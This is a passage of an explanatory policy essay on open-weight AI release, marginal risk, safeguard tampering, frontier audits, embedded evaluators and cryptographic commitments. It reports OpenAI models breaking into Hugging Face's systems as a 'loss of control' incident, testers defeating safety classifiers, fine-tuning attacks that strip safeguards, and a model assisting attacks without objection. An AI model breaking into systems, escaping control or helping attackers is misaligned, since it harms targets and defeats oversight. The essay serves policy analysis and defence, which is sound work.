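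Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used one called GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help protect itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was also cheaper than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at about $6 per task compared with about $15, on hacking tasks both models could reliably solve. A small security team can therefore check more of its code for the same money, but criminals benefit from the lower price too.

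Another argument for releasing weights is that it shifts power from developers to users. The developer of a closed model decides how it behaves for everyone who relies on it, while users of an open model can change its behaviour and keep using their own copy if the developer stops offering it. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models within hours of a government order, which could not have happened to a company running its own copy.

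Some supporters have a commercial interest in openness. Hugging Face's business depends on it. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models and, according to The Daily Signal, is a top US developer of them. Kapoor and colleagues, who include staff of Hugging Face and Meta, concede that the benefits for competition are limited. They estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. Free weights save other companies that expense, but they don't give those companies the means to train a successor, and they don't make the chip market less concentrated.

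### The case against release

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He thinks Delangue overstates the benefit to defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

The most persuasive objection to releasing weights is that a release is irreversible. A developer that wrongly withholds a safe model can still publish it later, but one that publishes a dangerous model can't take it back. This favours waiting when nobody is sure what a model can do, though not indefinitely, because researchers and defenders lose something for as long as the model stays closed.

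Closed models aren't completely safe either. Someone can steal the weights, and the developer can't recall a stolen copy. Users also find ways around a closed model's safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against comparing an open release with a closed one that is assumed to be safe.

Opponents also worry about helping rival states. A foreign military can use a published model without having to steal it or pay to train its own. This was a stronger argument for restricting releases when American companies published the best open models. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many tests, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored about 141, against almost 152 for Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot. An American company that withholds a model as capable as gpt-oss-120b now denies China very little, but publishing the weights of a leading closed model would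 still help China substantially.

### How much harm does a release add?

In 2023 the argument was mostly about future models. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that some models expected soon might be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that developers could pursue many of the goals of openness in other ways. Kapoor and colleagues replied that critics had to show a release's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information. They set out six steps:

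1. Identify the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models make the attack easier or the defences weaker.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' account of cyberattacks. This didn't prove the studies wrong. When they applied the steps themselves, they found little marginal risk from using open models to detect software flaws, but considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, which users were already making with open image models.

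The US government reached a similar position in July 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reported that it didn't have enough evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed.

The evidence on cyberattacks has changed. When programmers fix a security flaw in open-source software, such as a web browser, the corrected code often becomes public before users receive the update, and criminals can study the correction to find the flaw. This was possible before AI, but few people had the skills. Existing defences include automatic updates and keeping the details of flaws private.

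In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's newer open model, had turned such corrections into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. This is direct evidence for the fourth step. As for the fifth step, browser makers can shorten the gap between publishing a correction and delivering the update. The main uncertainty is how much risk the open weights add. Anthropic found that its public models, with their safeguards switched off, could also build attacks from patches, so the added risk depends partly on how well those safeguards work when they are on.

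In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the newest tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The first may still hold for large companies, but the third now looks doubtful.

The biological case remains harder to settle. Much of the information a small group without expert training would need to make a known pathogen was already public, and the group would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Kapoor and colleagues cited two early 2024 studies, from RAND and OpenAI, which found that access to a language model didn't significantly help people get that information compared with using the internet.

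Those studies tested much weaker models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and at working out why an experiment failed. Help with troubleshooting could replace some of the practical experience that novices lack. But good advice doesn't guarantee success in the lab, so these tests can't show how many more people could make a pathogen. The added probability of someone making one may be small, but the worst-case harm would be enormous.

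Marginal risk also depends on what the new model is compared with. The added risk will almost always look small next to an open model released last month, but ten such releases could together add a great deal. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, would not let researchers justify publishing something by saying that someone else soon will. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to adopt. This rule is sensible for a government or an industry agreement, but a single developer can fairly reply that its restraint achieves little if its competitors don't follow.

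### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

After the dispute over GPT-2, supporters of publication often borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers commonly publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe, writing at that time, accept that this practice usually helps defenders but doubt that the same is true of much AI research.

How much a release helps attackers depends on whether they would have acquired the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. For model weights, this includes people who could never afford to train the model. A leading intelligence agency gains less, because it may be able to build something similar. As models do more of the work without human help, using them takes less skill, so more attackers can benefit.

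Defenders benefit from publication if they learn something new from it, enough of them work on a solution, a solution exists, and people can adopt it easily. Software flaws often meet these conditions. A programmer can write a correction in days or weeks, it removes the flaw completely, and an automatic update can deliver it to millions of computers.

When a virus exploits a weakness in human biology, researchers may need years to develop a vaccine, and for some viruses, such as HIV, they still have none. Even a good vaccine has to reach people one at a time. Knowing how to make a pathogen therefore helps an attacker far more than it helps a doctor, unless the same knowledge leads quickly to a treatment.

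Some technical flaws are almost as hard to repair. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system. Old medical equipment and factory controllers may be as difficult to fix if nobody can update their software. AI can also exploit habits that no software update can change, such as trusting a familiar voice. Criminals have used it to fake a chief executive's voice over the telephone.

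### How far behind are open models?

The best open models match closed ones from several months earlier. Evaluators measure this lag by finding an older closed model with a similar score and counting the months between the two releases.

| Evaluator and date | Abilities measured | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
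| AISI, tests on models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

In May 2026 Epoch AI put the general gap at eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Estimates of the lag for any one model are imprecise. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored slightly above GPT-5 (August 2025) and slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), but all three uncertainty ranges overlap.

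AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this task as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. The simulated network had no staff trying to stop the intruder, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on well-defended companies. AISI also warns against applying its figures to other abilities, such as biology.

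These estimates don't establish that open models are steadily catching up. The lag AISI measured fell, but Epoch AI used different tests, so its October figure can't be used to tell whether the lag has since grown. In April 2026, AISI also measured some of its biggest ever increases in hacking ability, in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It said its figures couldn't be used to predict whether open models would match those increases on the same schedule. CAISI, the US testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but still significantly weaker than the best closed US models. According to The Decoder, a later joint test by AISI and CAISI put Moonshot's Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the American leaders, and K3 helped with attacks without objecting.

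A model's ranking can change from one benchmark to another. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both on a harder test of turning flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3 lags by six to seven months combines several tests, so it is probably a better guide to the model's overall ability.

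### What can defenders do with four to seven months?

AISI calls the lag between closed and open-weight models preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use it to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 after gaining access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. At the old rate of 30 a month, Mozilla would have fixed only 120 to 210 flaws during a lag of four to seven months. These counts don't measure how serious the flaws were, and the pace may drop once the model has found the easier ones. In Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), engineers also credit improvements in how they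 direct AI models and filter the results.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". That is plausible for Firefox, which has a dedicated security team and automatic updates. Other defenders have to get access to a strong model, fix the vulnerabilities it finds, and wait for users to install the fixes. A system is ready in time only if the total time for these three stages is shorter than the lag. The durations below are invented to show how much the answer can vary.

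| System | Access | Repair | Installation | Total | Exposed after a 4-month lag | Exposed after a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 0 months | 1 month | 1 month | 2 months | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Company server software | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | 6 months | 2 months | Not exposed |
| Hospital equipment | 2 months | 4 months | 12 months | 18 months | 14 months | 11 months |

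The company in the second row would benefit greatly from three extra months. The hospital would remain exposed for most of a year either way, and would be safer if it disconnected the equipment from the internet.

The delay helps only if defenders can use the stronger model and don't put off the defensive work. In June 2026 only selected trusted partners had Mythos 5, so a small software company outside that group could not have started until later.

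Delaying a model's release once also doesn't stop attackers from using later patches to find the flaws they fix. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox patches and got eight working attacks. On 21 patches for the core of Windows, where the source code isn't public, the model produced eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Once an open model can do this too, every new patch creates a risk for people who haven't installed it, however long defenders had to prepare before the model's release. Those people need faster updates. Mozilla usually keeps detailed reports of flaws private for several months after shipping the fix, but this protects slow updaters less if a model can reconstruct the flaw from the code.

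For biological weapons, having a few months to prepare helps only if someone uses them to improve defences that work against many pathogens, such as disease monitoring and stocks of protective equipment, because few other defences could be ready that soon. The best time to reduce the danger is earlier, while the developer is still building the model.

### Can safeguards survive modification?

Most attempts to build safeguards that users can't remove have failed. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, including five variants that other researchers had hardened. They tested up to 40 settings for each attack, as a determined attacker would. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant and useful answers. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74 while leaving most of the model's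 general knowledge intact.

Earlier claims of success had often rested on weak tests. Hossain and colleagues cite a review noting that inventors often reported that their safeguards withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers attacked the safeguards, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

A more promising method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) introduced a prominent version of this for open-weight models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, and cites a result that undoing it took up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps, or 305 million tokens of text.

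That is much better than several hundred steps, but it still takes little computation. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 7 billion parameters would need about 1.3 × 10^19 operations. A single high-end chip could do this in less than a day. The attacker may find it harder to collect that much relevant text and know which parts are accurate.

The protein study tested filtering on models that work with protein sequences instead of ordinary language. It removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins but not at others. Larger models lost more of this ability, and restoring it took more resources. This is encouraging, although even the largest model was tiny compared with a frontier model, and the result may not hold for language.

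Filtering information out of a model's training data can't stop a user from supplying it later. A model that knows nothing about a virus may still reason well about an uploaded paper on it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes this limitation and adds that researchers still don't know which training material produces which abilities. It recommends combining several kinds of protection.

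Filtering training data will probably work better for biology than for hacking. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses and lose little that most customers want. Finding security flaws uses the same knowledge as ordinary programming, so removing it would make the model much worse at programming, one of its most profitable uses. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities.

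### What governments and developers do now

The White House framework for reviewing frontier models covers only closed ones. It also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to people who described it to Axios. In August 2026, officials told companies they were considering extending it to open-weight models, The Daily Signal reported.

Excluding open models from the review is odd from a safety perspective, because the developer of a closed model can repair a fault after release, while a review of an open model is useful mainly before anyone downloads it. But a voluntary American review would do little about the most capable open models if their Chinese developers declined to take part, and it could burden American open developers without affecting their strongest competitors. Extending the review to open models would therefore make the most sense for an American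 model that was clearly more capable than those people could already download.

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of general-purpose models from some paperwork if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and a description of its architecture. They still have to publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

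Several strong open models appear to fall below the European threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, and that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 each took a little over 4 × 10^24. All three are also far below SB 53's threshold of 10^26. Newer models may exceed the European threshold, and the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds. But a developer that gets good results from little computing power, perhaps with help from distillation, can stay under a limit meant to identify the most dangerous models.

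Chinese developers have mostly continued to publish their weights. But in August Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, warning that the model was very good at exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). In the meantime it gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments. Two weeks is about half the time Mozilla took to make its 423 fixes, and any refusals Z.ai added to the model may not last long once users can modify it.

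## Can information be shared with some people and not others?

AI developers already show auditors, officials and courts information that they keep from the public. These recipients can check a company's claims without giving its secrets to competitors, but everyone else has to rely on what they report. In many current arrangements, the developer chooses who does the checking, limits what they see or can redact their findings.

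| Arrangement | Who sees the secret | Who vouches for it to the public | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | An auditor the company hires | The auditor, in a signed report | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| Embedded evaluation | Outside researchers working inside the company | The researchers, in published findings | The company limits what they can see or publish |
| Government testing | Officials | The agency, if it publishes anything | Officials may not be free to speak |
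| Anonymised incident report | A regulator | The regulator, in a summary | With few companies, useful details identify them |
| Private judicial review | A judge, sometimes also the other side's lawyers and experts | The judge, in a ruling | It is slow, and few judges know the technology |
| Whistleblower channel | The officials or managers an employee contacts | Nobody, unless officials act | Employees fear for their jobs |
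| Cryptographic proof | Only the developer | Anyone who checks the proof | The proven claim may be unimportant |

### Audits that companies pay for

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require large frontier developers to hire independent auditors, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) closely follows California's SB 53 but adds a yearly audit from January 2028.

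The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including the full text of documents that the company publishes with redactions. To protect its secrets, the company can make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The auditor then signs a report on whether the company substantially complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary of the report and a redacted copy of it.

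State officials also receive only the redacted copy. The act exempts any full copy they hold from the state's FOI law, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, but the act gives them no clear right to it. The audit tests compliance rather than safety, so a company that sets itself weak thresholds and follows them can pass.

The company chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois forbids either to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Good evidence that this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment there, Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings.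 These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

This would be harder to do for AI. A judgement about a model's safety is much more difficult to recheck than a pollution reading, and random assignment requires several auditors to choose from. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that few auditors will qualify at first, since financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. A state could still pay auditors from a fee on developers, which is how Illinois already covers the act's administrative costs.

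California regulates auditors but doesn't require audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits the law covers. Auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards. Governor Newsom signed the bill together with SB 813, which sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law (CIO Dive). In Congress, two legislators from different parties have circulated a draft that would have the federal government license and oversee such organisations and require large developers to hire them (DLA Piper (2026)).

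None of these laws settles how much an auditor needs to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, with auditors more confident in their conclusions at each higher level. At the first, an auditor spends a few weeks testing one system through the kind of interface customers use, with limited internal information. At the second, which takes months, the auditor sees part of the model's inner workings, unredacted safety arguments, samples of training logs and records of how the company divides its computing power. The auditor also interviews staff and can test the model without its safeguards. A published audit would be much easier to interpret if the auditor stated its level.

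### Evaluators inside the companies

Even a thorough test of a finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack took place long before there was a final version to test. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, therefore wants outside evaluators to follow training and internal use as they happen.

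Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Independent evaluators embedded in the company see that material and report their conclusions. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding such evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started to give this access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments.

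Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. But its first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will also pay Accenture for the evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators opposed, in an open letter, embedding anyone who has other significant business with the developer. METR seems a better choice by that standard.

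OpenAI named four assessors on November 16. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than an auditor.

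These assessors get more access than outside testers usually do, including to source code, training data and unreleased versions of models, but less than employees get. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

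*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's description of the publication terms. Under these terms, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say that it declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but says the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

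Apollo's right to describe its own restrictions partly addresses the worry that evaluators depend on the company for access, because readers can at least learn what Apollo could not check. But companies can still limit evaluators' access or stop using them altogether, as the Associated Press notes. An evaluator that expects to be invited back may also soften its wording, and no contract term would reveal that. Softened wording would be harder to hide if several evaluators worked separately, and evaluators would have less reason to soften their wording if a law guaranteed them access.

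In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but even justified dismissals could make other employees more guarded with future evaluators.

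### Officials, regulators and judges

Anthropic and OpenAI confidentially gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. Charnock and colleagues report that the testers found ways to defeat the safeguards, including prompts that worked across many kinds of request, and that the companies then used the findings to strengthen the safeguards. Publishing those prompts before the safeguards were strengthened would have helped attackers.

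The public learns only what an agency decides to release. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports, and a US official who reveals a company's confidential information without authority can go to prison. Officials could speak more freely if Congress required a short public statement after each test, giving the model, the dates, the subjects tested and whether the developer had fixed any serious problems. In a somewhat similar way, the US road-safety agency crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public, according to the Associated Press. A crash-test result doesn't tell a rival how to build the car. Developers might decline voluntary tests if they expected such statements, so the requirement would work best if testing were compulsory.

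Regulators can also publish what they learn from incident reports after removing the names. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have reported mistakes to NASA, which can't punish them and removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report within ten days. The system receives about 100,000 reports a year, so a single anonymous report is hard to trace.

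Frontier AI has too few developers for anonymised reports to hide a company's identity, and California's confidential filings have the same problem. Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but its first anonymised summary isn't due until January 2029. Delaying publication may protect a company better than anonymity does. A regulator could name the developer and describe the flaw after the developer has fixed it.

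A judge can read disputed records in private, as in FOIA cases. This helps most when only a few pages are in dispute, but the judge may not know whether a description of a training method would help a competitor. In other lawsuits, judges often let the opposing side's lawyers and experts examine secrets on condition that they don't share them, even with their own client. Judges can also appoint a neutral expert.

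Private inspection doesn't always go smoothly. In 2024, lawyers for *The New York Times*, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, searched the company's training data on machines that OpenAI provided. After more than 150 hours of work, the lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their search results, but that they had no reason to think this was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspaper had requested.

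A lawsuit can reveal information that no disclosure law requires companies to share. In November California sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). OpenAI may now have to give California documents that METR and Redwood never saw, and a judge will decide which documents stay sealed.

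### Employees who report problems

Employees often know about a danger before auditors do, but most have signed non-disclosure agreements. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the reports.

In California and Illinois, a frontier developer can no longer use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law. It also can't punish those employees for reporting one. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and tell the employee each month what they have done in response.

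Both laws define these employees narrowly, as people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices a problem must rely on general whistleblower laws. The two laws also protect disclosures only to state and federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and certain colleagues with authority to investigate. Neither list includes journalists or embedded evaluators, so an employee in Balesni's position couldn't count on these provisions. Adding evaluators who have agreed to confidentiality would be a small change with little risk to the company.

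The Illinois act also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30" from the state's FOI law, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. The state could probably withhold the reports on other grounds, but an employee deciding whether to make one might want more certainty.

Federal trade-secret law (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)) gives immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But much of what worries AI researchers is legal. A company that trains a dangerous model carelessly may not have broken any law, so an employee who reports it can't be sure the immunity applies.

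Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill this gap. It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, as well as security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. Employees who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and companies couldn't make them waive these rights in a contract. The bill was still pending when California enacted its own protections that September.

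Companies reasonably fear that an employee will misunderstand a project or use a safety complaint to take revenge. Confidential channels reduce the damage from such complaints, since an official can investigate a mistaken report without publishing any secrets. But officials can also ignore an accurate report, and an employee who then goes to a journalist loses most whistleblower protection.

### Proving a claim without revealing the secret

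All these arrangements ask the public to trust someone's summary. Cryptography can replace some of that trust with a calculation that anyone can check.

The simplest tool is a commitment, which fixes a file's contents without revealing them. It can use a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. With the common hash function SHA-256, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unpredictable file from its fingerprint, or to find two files with the same fingerprint. Finding two such files by the standard method would take about 2^128 attempts.

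Suppose an evaluator wants to test a model on 200 secret questions and later prove that it didn't change them to suit the result:

1. The evaluator puts the questions in a file, adds a long random number and publishes the file's fingerprint.
2. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, also with a random number, to fix which version is being tested.
3. The evaluator runs the test and publishes the score.
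4. The evaluator later releases the file. If the questions are dangerous, it shows them only to a second auditor.
5. Anyone who has the file can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the published one.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if a company committed to a file containing only "pass" or "fail", anyone could calculate both fingerprints and see which one matched. The evaluator can also commit to each question separately, release a few and save the rest for the next model.

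A matching fingerprint proves that the questions are the original ones, but not that they were good, that nobody leaked them to the developer, or that the evaluator reported the score honestly. To check the score, someone would normally have to rerun the test with the model's weights.

A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this. The developer converts the model's calculations into a very large set of equations and produces a short proof that they hold for the weights it committed to. A verifier can then confirm, without learning the weights, that this model gave these answers. But the proofs are slow to produce. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, so 1,000 test questions could take ten days.

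Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder, because training repeats a larger calculation many times. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image model with only 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years, and frontier models are thousands of times larger. Letting an auditor rerun randomly chosen parts of the training requires less computation, but the auditor then sees the data and methods.

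A proof about one model can't show that a company isn't secretly training another. Ruling that out requires some monitoring of computing power. Besides his test for busy chips, Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would collect these records from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that the records came from a declared training run. If a hidden run used 1,000 of a company's 100,000 chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. This scheme would ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe, but chips would need tamper-resistant records, and inspectors would need to know where all the chips are.

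Some recent data-centre chips can keep a model and test questions encrypted during use, and sign a statement of which software ran. In principle, this would let an evaluator test a developer's model without either seeing the other's secrets. Both would have to trust the chip's maker. Researchers with physical access to machines have also broken similar protections, which is a serious weakness when the developer owns the machine.

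Developers can already use commitments, which cost almost nothing. A developer subject to the Illinois act could publish a fingerprint of its full audit report beside the redacted copy. If a court or the attorney general obtained the full report years later, they could use the fingerprint to check that it had not been changed since.
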